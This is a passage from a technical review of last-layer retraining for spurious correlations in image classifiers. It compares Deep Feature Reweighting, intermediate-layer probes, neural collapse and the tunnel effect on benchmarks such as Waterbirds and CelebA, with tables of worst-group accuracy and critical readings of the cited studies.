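| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| New head, balanced validation images | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |
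| New head, balanced training images | 90.2 | 97.0 | 80.7 | 90.6 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |

DFR roughly matches group DRO, which needs a group label for every training image. The comparison slightly favors DFR, which fits weights to validation images that group DRO uses only to choose settings. Average accuracy falls because it is weighted by the mix of groups in the training data, where the background helps predict the class.

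Fitting the new head to the extractor's training images works less well than using new images, especially on CelebA. The extractor has already fitted its training images, so their representations are probably easier to separate than those of new images. In an experiment that supports this explanation, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from the extractor's training data, which lowered worst-group accuracy to 31.9% on Waterbirds and 21.7% on CelebA. A new head fitted to balanced training images then raised it to 89.9% and 89.0%. The CelebA result was better than the 80.7% from an extractor that had been trained on the minority group, blond men.

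Kirichenko and colleagues also found out why changing the last layer's weights is enough on Waterbirds. They compared the class scores for a full image with the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, and the two partial scores added up to approximately the full score. The network therefore processes bird and background almost independently, so a retrained last layer can shrink the background's contribution without losing much of the bird's.

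### Networks with zero worst-group accuracy

The Colored MNIST and Dominoes experiments tested networks that had failed completely on the worst group. For Colored MNIST, Kirichenko and colleagues used five classes of two digits each, and five colours. Digit shape always predicted the class. They trained a small convolutional network and fitted a new head to images with random colours. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent.

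| Images whose colour matches the class | Standard training | New head |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 94.5 | – |
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 90% | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

A new head recovers nearly all the lost accuracy at correlations up to 95%. At 99.5%, accuracy is still 14 points below that of the network trained without the correlation, so the correlation has evidently damaged the features as well as the head. The 77.3% in the last row is only weak evidence that the network learned digit shapes, because Alain and Bengio's probes could identify digits with 98% accuracy from a network with random weights.

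In the Dominoes experiments, when the digit in the top half matched the class in 95% or 99% of images, a new head could identify the lower half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone, whether it showed digits, clothing or vehicles. When the match was perfect, the new head failed only for vehicles. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that recovery fails when a perfect correlation coincides with a large gap in difficulty between the core and spurious features.

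They also ran a control that weakens the result for clothing. They trained networks only on the top digit, a 0 or a 1, and then fitted a new head to distinguish the lower halves. These heads reached 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. At a perfect correlation, the networks trained on whole Dominoes images did about as well as this control on clothing and vehicles, and clearly better only on digits (99% against 92.5%). Clothing was therefore decodable at that correlation mainly because features that separate a 0 from a 1 also help to separate a coat from a dress. At correlations of 95% and 99%, the networks trained on whole images beat the control in every version, so they had learned something about the core feature.

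### Architecture and pretraining

Fitting a new head in the same way to different extractors also shows which extractor has the better features. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) uses this test to compare standard training with methods designed to protect small groups. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO. With new heads, it was 91.1% for standard training and 90.0% for group DRO. Across four image and two text datasets, none of the special methods beat standard training by more than one or two points once both had new heads.

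Training a new head also did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on satellite photographs, where the validation images came from later years than the training images. Group DRO had evidently already produced a good head, and its extractor was no better than a standard one. This is strong evidence that, on these benchmarks, most of the avoidable harm comes from how the head weights the features.

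The penalty on large weights had a similar effect. On CelebA, training without it gave the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the settings, about five points below the best, but the highest after the head was retrained.

Architecture and pretraining made a much larger difference. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on satellite photographs and chest X-rays. Except on the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after retraining rose almost linearly with ordinary accuracy, for both convolutional networks and transformers. The best model, a large ConvNeXt, reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

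The table shows how much of this depends on ImageNet, using Kirichenko and colleagues' worst-group accuracies (%) for a ResNet-50 with a new head.

| How the extractor learned | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset itself | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| ImageNet only | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| The dataset itself only | 53.9 | 85.0 |

On Waterbirds, most of the useful features come from ImageNet, because the dataset is too small for a network to learn them from scratch. The well-known jump from 74.9% to 92.9% is therefore weak evidence of what a network learns from skewed data. For this reason, Izmailov and colleagues warn against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. One of their ConvNeXt models scored 94.0% before any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% after. CelebA provides better evidence, because an extractor trained there from random weights on only skewed data still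 supported a worst-group accuracy of 85.0%.

### How much reaches the head

When a new head succeeds, the penultimate representation must contain core information in a form that a linear classifier can use, but it may not contain all of the core information in that form. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a normal ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The network chose the shape in 21.4% of the decisions that matched either shape or texture. Fitting a new head on Stylized ImageNet, where texture is unreliable, raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on the same images raised it to 81.4%. Much of what a network can learn about shape was therefore either missing from the normal network's final representation or too hard for a linear head to extract.

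Spurious information also survives. Izmailov and colleagues fitted balanced heads to predict the background instead of the bird, and these reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Training on Waterbirds did not consistently make the background easier or harder to decode. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode in many models, though their original heads still relied on it. In artificial data, *Complexity Matters* (2024) likewise found that retraining reduces the weight on a spurious part of the network without removing that part.

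A low weight on the background features is enough as long as the new head's training data resemble the images it will later classify. The network still encodes the background, so another head trained on skewed data could use it.

### Which block to tune

Lee and colleagues, whose fine-tuning experiments favoured the head on Waterbirds and CelebA, found that other changes in the data call for other blocks. They distinguish three kinds of change:

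| What changes | Example | Best part to tune |
|---|---|---|
| The pixels | Noise or blur added to photographs | First block |
| The kinds of object within a class | Different vegetables in the class "vegetable" | A middle block |
| The link between features and labels | Labels swapped, or a spurious correlation removed | Head |

On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, tuning only the first block beat tuning the whole network by almost three points. Lee and colleagues argue that the part to tune is the one whose function has changed. Noise alters the pixels but not what makes something a cat. When a correlation between background and class disappears, the images within each group look the same as before, and only how well the background predicts the class has changed.

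Two tests with a vision transformer fit this account. On medical images from different hospitals, where the lighting varies, tuning only the first layer gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for tuning the whole network and 90.1% for tuning only the head. On satellite photographs from different regions and years, tuning only the last three blocks gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for the whole network and 36.9% for the head. Retraining only the head is therefore not always the best way to adapt a network to new data.

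Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained several layers from scratch on balanced validation images from Waterbirds and CelebA. The table shows worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Part retrained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 93.1 | 88.3 |
| Head and last convolution | 93.1 | 87.2 |
| Last residual block | 90.7 | 83.0 |
| Whole network | 35.6 | 77.8 |

These results show that training a new head is the best use of a small balanced dataset, but the convolutional layers may still be flawed. A few hundred images are enough to reweight existing features but not to learn better ones, and Lee and colleagues expect tuning more layers to improve results when data are plentiful.

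### Noise in the core feature

In the benchmarks discussed so far, the core feature predicts the class almost perfectly. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) argue in *Freeze then Train* that last-layer retraining depends on this. They define core noise as randomness in the label that the core feature can't explain, and spurious noise as how loosely the spurious feature follows the label. Standard Waterbirds has 0% core noise and 5% spurious noise.

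Their theory uses a linear network with two layers. In training, the label y depends on the core features x₁, and the spurious features x₂ depend on the label:

y = x₁β + ε_core

x₂ = yγᵀ + ε_spu

At test time, x₂ is only the noise ε_spu. If η²_core and η²_spu are the variances of the two kinds of noise, the network minimises its training loss by giving the core signal a share

α = η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu)

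of the weight and the spurious signal the rest. Suppose the spurious noise has twice the standard deviation of the core noise. Then α is 0.8, and the network relies mostly on the core feature. If the core noise is twice as large instead, α is 0.2. A new head would have to multiply the learned mixture by five to restore the full core signal, and this would also multiply the noise from the spurious features by five.

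Ye and colleagues prove that when core noise is smaller than spurious noise, the test error after long training is at most 1 + η²_core/η²_spu times the lowest possible error. In the first case above, this bound is 1.25 times the lowest possible error. When core noise is much larger than spurious noise, the error can be many times the lowest possible. The proofs assume unlimited data and a representation with far fewer dimensions than the input.

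Freeze then Train tested this on Waterbirds by giving some of the training images the wrong label. The validation images, used to fit the new heads, had the same share of wrong labels, while the test labels were correct. The paper's proposed remedy, also called Freeze then Train, keeps a quarter of the features fixed as summaries of the ImageNet representation, computed without labels, and trains the rest as usual. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent after retraining the head.

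| Wrong labels | ImageNet features only | Standard training | Freeze then Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2 | 95.0 | 94.5 |
| 4% | 92.6 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| 6% | 93.0 | 90.8 | 92.8 |
| 10% | 93.1 | 87.6 | 92.4 |

Standard training starts to do harm at 6%, just above the spurious noise of 5%, as the theory predicts. The wrong labels in the validation set can't be the main cause, because heads on the ImageNet features used the same labels and stayed at about 93%. These figures aren't comparable with Kirichenko and colleagues' worst-group accuracies, because Ye and colleagues divided the images only by background. That makes two groups instead of four and hides some of the errors on rare combinations.

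The effect varied between datasets. Across 25 combinations of core and spurious noise on Dominoes images, training on the dataset changed accuracy after retraining by between −12 and +6.7 points. On CelebA, training still helped at 10% core noise, but the gain shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5.

### Skin lesions with coloured patches

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions to test whether a new head stops using the spurious feature. In the training data, 46% of the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin next to them, and none of the malignant ones did. To balance the groups in the validation and test sets, the researchers pasted patches onto half of the malignant images. The table gives the accuracy for each group in per cent.

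| Group | Standard training | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before retraining, and report that its accuracy rises from 64.4% to 85.8%. But after retraining, benign lesions without patches have the lowest accuracy, so worst-group accuracy by the usual definition rises only to 77.7%.

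The patch was probably not the main reason the original network missed malignant lesions, since it missed just as many when there was no patch. A more likely cause is that only 12% of the training images showed malignant lesions. A new head fitted to equal numbers of both classes would predict "malignant" more often, which would explain why accuracy rose for malignant lesions and fell for benign lesions without patches.

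Le and colleagues conclude that the new head still responds to patches. They cite heatmaps that still highlight the patch, but acknowledge that such maps may be inaccurate. The group accuracies are more direct evidence, since the new head was 13 points more accurate on malignant lesions with a patch than on those without one. The head may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, because every pasted patch in its training data was on a malignant lesion. If so, the attempt to balance the data introduced a new spurious feature.

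They also found that DFR set 96% of the head's weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. These zeros don't show that the remaining features are purely core, because DFR's penalty is designed to produce zeros and some of the units that kept large weights responded to both lesion and patch. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) also describes such mixing within channels as a key limit on DFR.

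### Why a new head helps

Earlier work had reported that retraining the head could help even when the new data were as unbalanced as the original training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first hypothesized that neural collapse biases the original head. In neural collapse, the representations of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point, which the largest group would dominate. Held-out images would not collapse this way, so a head retrained on them could find a fairer boundary, the one with the widest margin between the classes.

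The experiments contradicted this hypothesis. Relative to the distance between classes, the spread within classes did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual amount of training. New heads were still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. On Waterbirds, a group's margin correlated only weakly with its accuracy (0.27 to 0.29).

Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, separately in the original training data and the retraining data. Retraining the last layer brought significant gains only when the retraining data were more balanced than the original data, and less balanced data made the network worse. After retraining at a given ratio, worst-group accuracy was close to that of a whole network trained at that ratio. The correlation between the two was at least 0.90 on Waterbirds, but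 ranged from 0.35 to 0.93 on CelebA. A small Swin transformer gave similar results to the ResNet-50.

They conclude that the apparent exceptions had balanced the groups indirectly. One such method, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out image a weight proportional to

exp(−γp)

where p is the probability that the original network gives the correct class, and γ is a setting. If γ is 4, an image with p = 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of one with p = 0.9. Images that contradict the spurious correlation tend to have a low p, so they count for more even though nobody has labelled the groups. Exact balance isn't necessary either. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) replaced DFR's balanced set with an unbalanced one of the same size, chosen by its own allocation method, and kept the same worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA.

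Hill and colleagues leave open how better balance changes the weights on core and spurious features. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, identify a bias in the head itself that balanced data may have to overcome. Training usually penalises the squared size of the head's weights. Along directions in which the representation varies independently, this penalty equals

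τ Σⱼ vⱼ² / λⱼ

where λⱼ is the variance along direction j, vⱼ is how much a typical change in that direction affects the score, and τ is the strength of the penalty. If the background varies along a direction with a variance of 25 and the bird along one with a variance of 1, the background can affect the score just as much for a twenty-fifth of the cost. The head will then favour the background even if the extractor represents both features perfectly well.

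Whitening removes this preference by rescaling the representation so that every direction has the same variance. Without group labels, it raised the worst-group accuracy of a new head on Waterbirds by 13.5 points, and it also helped on CelebA. Adding it to DFR brought a further gain on Waterbirds but no significant one on CelebA, where DFR's heads already relied much less on high-variance directions. Whitening can only help if the spurious feature is the one with high variance. Holstege and colleagues found no significant improvement on a dataset of sentence pairs where the spurious feature is a negation word such as "never".

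## Classifiers built on intermediate layers

Last-layer retraining can only use information that reaches the penultimate representation, so a classifier on an earlier layer might do better. Uselis and Oh (2025) tested this in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, where "OOD" (out of distribution) describes test images that differ systematically from the training images. They fitted a linear probe to every layer of a frozen network and measured each probe's accuracy on validation images that resemble the test images rather than the training images. They then kept the most accurate probe below the penultimate representation, discarded the layers above it and tested the shortened network. Deep Feature Reweighting corresponds to a probe on the penultimate representation, fitted to group-balanced data.

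Uselis and Oh count eight layers in a ResNet below the classification head. The first three are the initial convolution and the simple operations that follow it. The table lists the other five and their output sizes in a ResNet-50.

| Layer | Part of the network | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stage 1 | 802,816 |
| 5 | Stage 2 | 401,408 |
| 6 | Stage 3 | 200,704 |
| 7 | Stage 4 | 100,352 |
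| 8 | Global average pooling | 2,048 |

Layer 8 contains the same maps as layer 7, averaged over all positions. The probes use every number in a layer's output, so a probe on layer 7 has 49 times as many inputs as one on layer 8.

### Biased and balanced fitting data

The experiments cover four kinds of change between training and test images. Uselis and Oh count nine datasets, although their list has ten.

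| What changes | Datasets |
|---|---|
| How well colour predicts the label | Colored MNIST |
| The relative sizes of the groups | Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiCelebA |
| Noise, blur and other corruption | CIFAR-10C, CIFAR-100C |
| The style or content of the pictures | ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, Cue-Conflict, Silhouette |

MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with more than one spurious feature. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Uselis and Oh used the ResNet-50 networks that Kirichenko and colleagues had published, five for each dataset.

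The probes were fitted under two conditions. The "few-shot" condition used images from the shifted data, which for the three group datasets means equal numbers from each group. The "zero-shot" condition used the original biased training images. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Original head | Biased data, last representation | Biased data, best earlier layer | Balanced data, last representation | Balanced data, best earlier layer |
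|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 79.4 | 87.1 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 56.0 | 82.0 | 88.6 | 89.7 |
| MultiCelebA | – | 20.8 | 46.0 | 76.4 | 79.6 |

Linear classifiers fitted to biased data do 8 to 26 points better on earlier layers than on the penultimate layer, but most of this difference disappears when the data is balanced. The penultimate layer therefore still contains nearly all the core information that a linear classifier could get from an earlier layer, at least on Waterbirds and CelebA. However, a classifier fitted to biased data relies more on the spurious feature when it uses the penultimate layer.

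On Waterbirds, this change happens unexpectedly at pooling, the only operation between layers 7 and 8. In a separate comparison of depths, the two layers tied when the data was balanced, at 94.0% and 93.9%. With biased data, layer 7 reached 86.7%, which is within the margin of error of the best result in the table, and layer 8 reached 79.4%. Both layers come after stage 4, so that stage can't be responsible for the seven-point gap.

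Pooling doesn't give the classifier anything new to use, because an average is a weighted sum. If m_jp is the value of map j at position p, then a head with weights w_j computes

Σⱼ wⱼ (1/49) Σₚ m_jp = Σⱼ Σₚ (wⱼ/49) m_jp

The right-hand side is a linear probe on layer 7, so such a probe could copy any head on layer 8, including one that relies on the background. The fitting procedure found a better solution. This may be because a probe on the unpooled maps can weight the middle and the edges of the picture differently, which may help it separate the bird from its surroundings. The larger number of inputs may also have changed which solution the procedure reached.

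The CelebA results are better evidence against the later convolutional stages. With biased data, a probe on layer 5, the output of stage 2, had a worst-group accuracy of 80.6%, compared with 56.0% after pooling. Stages 3 and 4 lie between these two points in the network. This fits Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that training only stage 4 and the head on skewed CelebA data brought back most of the extra error. One weakness of the comparison is that blond men are the worst group, so worst-group accuracy also rises if a probe simply predicts "blond" more often.

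*SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for sound classifiers, gives similar results outside vision. It reports that changing the background sound already lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on the first convolutional stage, and that the loss was largest, at about ten points, for those built on the final representation. However, the early classifiers were less accurate to begin with, so they had less accuracy to lose.

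### Does the last representation lose the core feature?

On some of the other datasets, the last representation did worse than an earlier layer. With classifiers fitted on shifted data, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat it by 16.8 points on Colored MNIST, 6.3 on CIFAR-10C and 1.6 on CIFAR-100C. On MultiCelebA, the table implies a gain of 3.2 points, but Uselis and Oh report 6.3 elsewhere. The 1.1-point gain on CelebA is too close to the margin of error to be strong evidence of a difference.

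The loss on Colored MNIST is large, but almost inevitable given the dataset. Uselis and Oh used the version with flipped labels, so keeping the shape would have helped the network little, and Ye and colleagues' theory of core noise predicts that last-layer retraining will do badly here. The best layer of the ResNet-18 was layer 6, the output of stage 3, with either kind of fitting data. Digits are easy to decode from random layers, so the earlier layers may simply have preserved more of the original image. Even so, the later layers made the digits harder for a linear classifier to use.

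CIFAR-10C consists of corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images. It has no spurious feature, so it only tests whether a layer keeps information that remains useful under noise or blur. Uselis and Oh ran their two main controls on this kind of data. To test whether earlier layers do better because their outputs are larger, they reduced every layer's output to 512 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. To test whether later layers contain the information in a form that linear probes can't use, they tried probes with a hidden layer of 512 ReLU units. The table shows accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-18.

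| Layer | Original size | Linear probe | Linear probe, 512 numbers | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (stage 2) | 8,192 | 74.3 | 71.4 | 75.1 |
| 6 (stage 3) | 4,096 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 75.7 |
| 7 (stage 4) | 2,048 | 70.4 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| 8 (pooling) | 512 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 71.0 |

The non-linear results come from a separate run, in which the linear probes scored up to 0.4 points higher than in the table. Stage 3 beats the last representation by more than four points in every comparison. Stage 4 of this network seems to discard information that would help with corrupted images, and a modest non-linear probe can't recover it.

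These controls don't rule out an effect of the number of inputs on the group datasets. In the CIFAR experiment, the largest layer gives the probe 16 times as many inputs as the smallest, but for a ResNet-50 on CelebA, stage 2 gives it 196 times as many as the pooled representation. Uselis and Oh argue that more inputs don't necessarily give better results, because accuracy on images like the training ones is usually highest near the end of the network, where the output is smallest. That is a fair point about ordinary accuracy, but the number of inputs could still affect how much a probe fitted to biased data relies on the spurious feature.

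### How they chose the layer

The biased condition is not strictly "zero-shot", because although the probes learned only from biased images, Uselis and Oh used shifted validation images to choose the layer, the learning rate and the strength of the penalty on the weights. This use of shifted images may also partly explain why a new head outperformed the old one in the first comparison, although both were fitted to the same biased data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 79.4% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 56.0% on CelebA.

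Someone with only biased validation images would probably choose the wrong layer, because ordinary accuracy tends to rise with depth. If balanced validation images are available, fitting a new head to them could work better, giving 92.9% rather than 87.1% on Waterbirds and 88.6% rather than 82.0% on CelebA. The results for biased data are therefore more useful as evidence about the layers than as a practical remedy.

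The claim that earlier layers need less balanced data has a similar problem, because the experiment behind it still needed all of the group labels. It used at most 3% of the balanced images for training, which is about 15 images on Waterbirds, and the rest for validation. With that little training data, the best earlier layer beat last-layer retraining by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA.

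Training the probes on all the balanced data left no separate validation images. Uselis and Oh say in one place that they then chose the layer using the test images, and in another that they used the images used to fit the probes. Choosing the best of several layers on the test images gives the earlier layers an unfair advantage, which could explain the entire 1.1-point difference on CelebA.

The best layer also varies between tasks. Even with the same architecture and type of corruption, the best layer on CIFAR-10C was often not the best on CIFAR-100C. The only consistent pattern was that layer 7 did better than layer 8. These layers are again the same maps before and after pooling.

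### Sensitivity or memorisation

Uselis and Oh explain their results by saying that intermediate layers are less sensitive to shifts in the data. To measure sensitivity, they take the training images and the test images of one group, such as blond men, and compare the distances between their representations. If D(A, B) is the mean squared distance between images in set A and images in set B, the score at each layer is

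| 1 − D(train, test) / D(train, train) |

A score of 0 means that test images are as far from the training images as the training images are from each other. On CelebA and MultiCelebA, small groups scored much higher at the penultimate representation than at earlier layers, while the scores of large groups changed less.

This score probably doesn't measure a shift. Both sets of images show blond men, and the link between hair colour and gender can't change within a group that has only one value of each. The main difference is that the network learned from one of the sets. Suppose it has memorised the blond men in its training data and moved them close together, with a mean squared distance of 10. If unseen blond men lie at a mean squared distance of 25 from them, the score is 1.5 without any shift in the kind of image. Comparing two sets of unseen blond men would separate memorisation from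 a real shift.

Memorisation would also explain the results of the biased probes. The trained network may have moved the final representations of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land close to those of other waterbirds. A new head could then rely on the background and still classify all 56 correctly. In an earlier layer, where these images still resemble landbirds on land, relying on the background would misclassify them, so training would make the probe rely more on the bird. Uselis and Oh mention memorisation of minority images as a possible cause.

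A second measure compares single units. Uselis and Oh sort each unit's values into 40 bins and compute the total variation distance between the histograms for two sets of images, which is 0 if the histograms are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. On the group datasets they again compare training images with unseen ones, and on MultiCelebA they use only 40 images at a time. If a unit's values were spread evenly over the bins, two random samples of 40 images from the same source would already differ by about 0.5.

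The CIFAR version of this test avoids both problems. It compares 10,000 unseen clean images with corrupted ones. The distances between the two sets were generally smaller in intermediate layers than in the last, and layers with larger distances had lower accuracy. This is good evidence that noise disturbs the last layer's representation more than intermediate ones, but it doesn't show much about backgrounds or gender.

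### Selecting features from all layers

Instead of choosing one layer, a classifier can combine features from the whole network. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, added this idea to Deep Feature Reweighting. They train a ResNet-50 as usual, join the outputs of all its layers into one long list of features, and fit a linear classifier to group-balanced data. A penalty called the group lasso pushes all of a feature's weights towards zero together. Each feature j then gets the score

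sⱼ = √(Σₖ wⱼₖ²)

where wⱼₖ is its weight for class k. The method keeps a small percentage of features with the highest scores and fits a new classifier to them, again on balanced data that the network hasn't seen in training.

The table shows worst-group accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs. HAM10000 is a collection of skin lesion photographs.

| Dataset | Last layer only | Features from all layers |
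|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0 ± 0.7 | 88.6 ± 0.5 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.9 ± 0.5 |
| HAM10000 | 67.3 ± 2.6 | 69.7 ± 1.8 |

These results only weakly support using earlier layers. The gain on HAM10000 is within the variation between runs. The method lost almost two points on Waterbirds, though Hameed and colleagues call the two results very close. Only CelebA shows a clear gain, and that gain depends on a low baseline. Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.3% on CelebA from the last layer alone, and Uselis and Oh got 88.6%.

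Most of the selected features also came from the end of the network, which suggests that the useful information is concentrated there. When Hameed and colleagues selected features with unbalanced data, more of them came from lower layers. They attribute this to strong spurious features in those layers, but they didn't test which selected features were spurious. If they are right, earlier layers also contain spurious information, and the advantage Uselis and Oh found with biased data must have another explanation.

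### Neural collapse

One proposed cause of the last representation's weakness is neural collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). It can develop when training continues after the network already classifies every training image correctly, and it has four parts:

- The representations of all training images in a class shrink to a single point, the class mean.
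- The class means spread out evenly. Seen from their common centre, any two of K means form an angle with a cosine of −1/(K − 1), which is 180 degrees for two classes and about 96 degrees for ten.
- The head's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The head chooses the class with the nearest mean.

The usual measure of the first part is

NC₁ = (1/K) tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Here Σ_W is the within-class covariance, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, † denotes the pseudo-inverse, and tr is the trace. The measure approaches 0 as the classes collapse.

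Complete collapse would remove the difference between a waterbird on land and a waterbird on water, at least in the training images. These images would be reduced to two points, one for each class, and a head fitted to them would have no basis for favouring the direction that encodes the bird over the one that encodes the background. Balanced new images needn't collapse, so a head fitted to them could still learn to use the bird. This matches the contrast between the two conditions on Waterbirds.

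Neural collapse also occurs in intermediate layers. In *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023) found that the spread within classes shrinks relative to the spread between them in deeper layers. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) found some collapse in most intermediate layers of several architectures, usually more in deeper ones. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026), however, describes the effect as weaker in intermediate layers.

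Uselis and Oh checked this in their CIFAR networks with a simpler measure. For two classes i and j, it is

(Varᵢ + Varⱼ) / (2 ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²)

where μ is a class mean and Var the average squared distance from it. The value was lowest, meaning the most collapse, at the penultimate representation, even for corrupted images. The earlier layers that did better on those images had collapsed less, but this is only a correlation across a few layers.

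There may be little collapse on the standard benchmarks for spurious features. Hill and colleagues found none on Waterbirds or CelebA, and NC₁ for training images stayed within a factor of ten of its value for held-out images. However, they computed NC₁ from all 100,352 values before pooling. Pooling averages out variation in where things appear in the image, so the pooled representation could be more collapsed than their results suggest. NC₁ also averages over all images in a class, so memorising a few dozen minority images would barely change it.

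A strong correlation can even prevent collapse. In *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained networks for 500 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on a biased version in which the type of image corruption matches the class for 95% of images. On the ordinary data, the measures of collapse fell towards zero. On the biased data, they fell quickly for about 60 epochs, while the network learned the images that follow the correlation, and then levelled off. The network went on to fit the exceptions in the training data, but test images that contradict the correlation still had low accuracy and didn't form tight clusters. The final representation had formed around the spurious feature early in training and changed little afterwards.

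Wang and colleagues base a remedy on this observation. During training, they attach a fixed vector to each image's final representation to indicate the image's value of the spurious feature. The head can then get the spurious information from this vector, so the rest of the network can learn the core feature. At test time, they replace the vector with zeros. The method needs the value of the spurious feature for every training image.

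### The tunnel effect

Another explanation concerns all the late layers of a network. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) proposed that a sufficiently large network splits into an extractor, whose layers make the classes linearly separable, and a tunnel, whose layers mainly compress the extractor's output. They placed the start of the tunnel at the first layer where a linear probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy.

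| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 7 |
| ResNet-34 | Layer 20 | Layer 29 | Layer 17 |

Within the tunnel, the number of directions with noticeable variation fell to about the number of classes. Masarczyk and colleagues then took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes to ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and fell in the layers after it. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels. Making a fully connected network deeper lengthened the tunnel but not the extractor.

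All of these networks learned from images of 32 by 32 pixels. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, varied the conditions across 64 networks and 8,604 probes. They measured the effect by the share of accuracy on new datasets that survives to the end of the network:

100 × (accuracy at the penultimate representation) / (accuracy at the best layer)

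Of the 64 networks, 39 had a strong tunnel, with less than 80% retained, and 4 had almost none. Random cropping and flipping of the training images raised the average percentage retained from 64.3% to 78.4%, while increasing the depth of a VGG network from 11 to 17 layers lowered it from 89.2% to 69.4%. More classes and higher resolution also raised it. Among eight well-known networks trained on the full ImageNet, most had no tunnel, and the two versions of ResNet-50 had a weak one. Harun and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis, proposing that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data and can take up the whole network.

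They also found that tunnels do more than compress representations. They trained a ResNet-18 on 50 ImageNet classes and then on 50 others. When they replaced the late layers of the final network with those saved after the first task, accuracy on the second task fell from 78.0% to 46.1%. A similar swap had made no difference in Masarczyk and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10.

This gives no clear prediction for spurious features. Waterbirds and CelebA have only two classes, which should favour a long tunnel, but their images are large and most of the networks start from ImageNet weights, which should favour a short one. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) also reports that collapse in intermediate layers depends heavily on the number of classes, image resolution and data augmentation. Harun and colleagues said that biased datasets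 still needed to be tested.

The tunnel studies also differ in testing probes on new classes. These probes need features that the original task could ignore, so compression towards the original classes will hurt their accuracy. The shape of the bird is part of the original task, so compression should preserve it unless the network uses the background instead. On Waterbirds, the tie between layers 7 and 8 under balanced data doesn't rule out an earlier tunnel, since both layers come after the last convolution. But a worst-group accuracy of about 93% makes a serious loss from such a tunnel unlikely.

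### Transformers

In Uselis and Oh's experiments, vision transformers gained less from earlier layers than ResNets did. When the classifiers were fitted on shifted data, transformers gained 1.1 points on Colored MNIST, compared with 16.8 for a ResNet, and 1.3 points on CIFAR-10C. On CIFAR-100C, their best earlier layer was 0.2 points worse than the last. The type of architecture may not be the reason, because when Harun and colleagues compared how eight variables influence the tunnel effect, the choice between convolutional networks and transformers mattered least.

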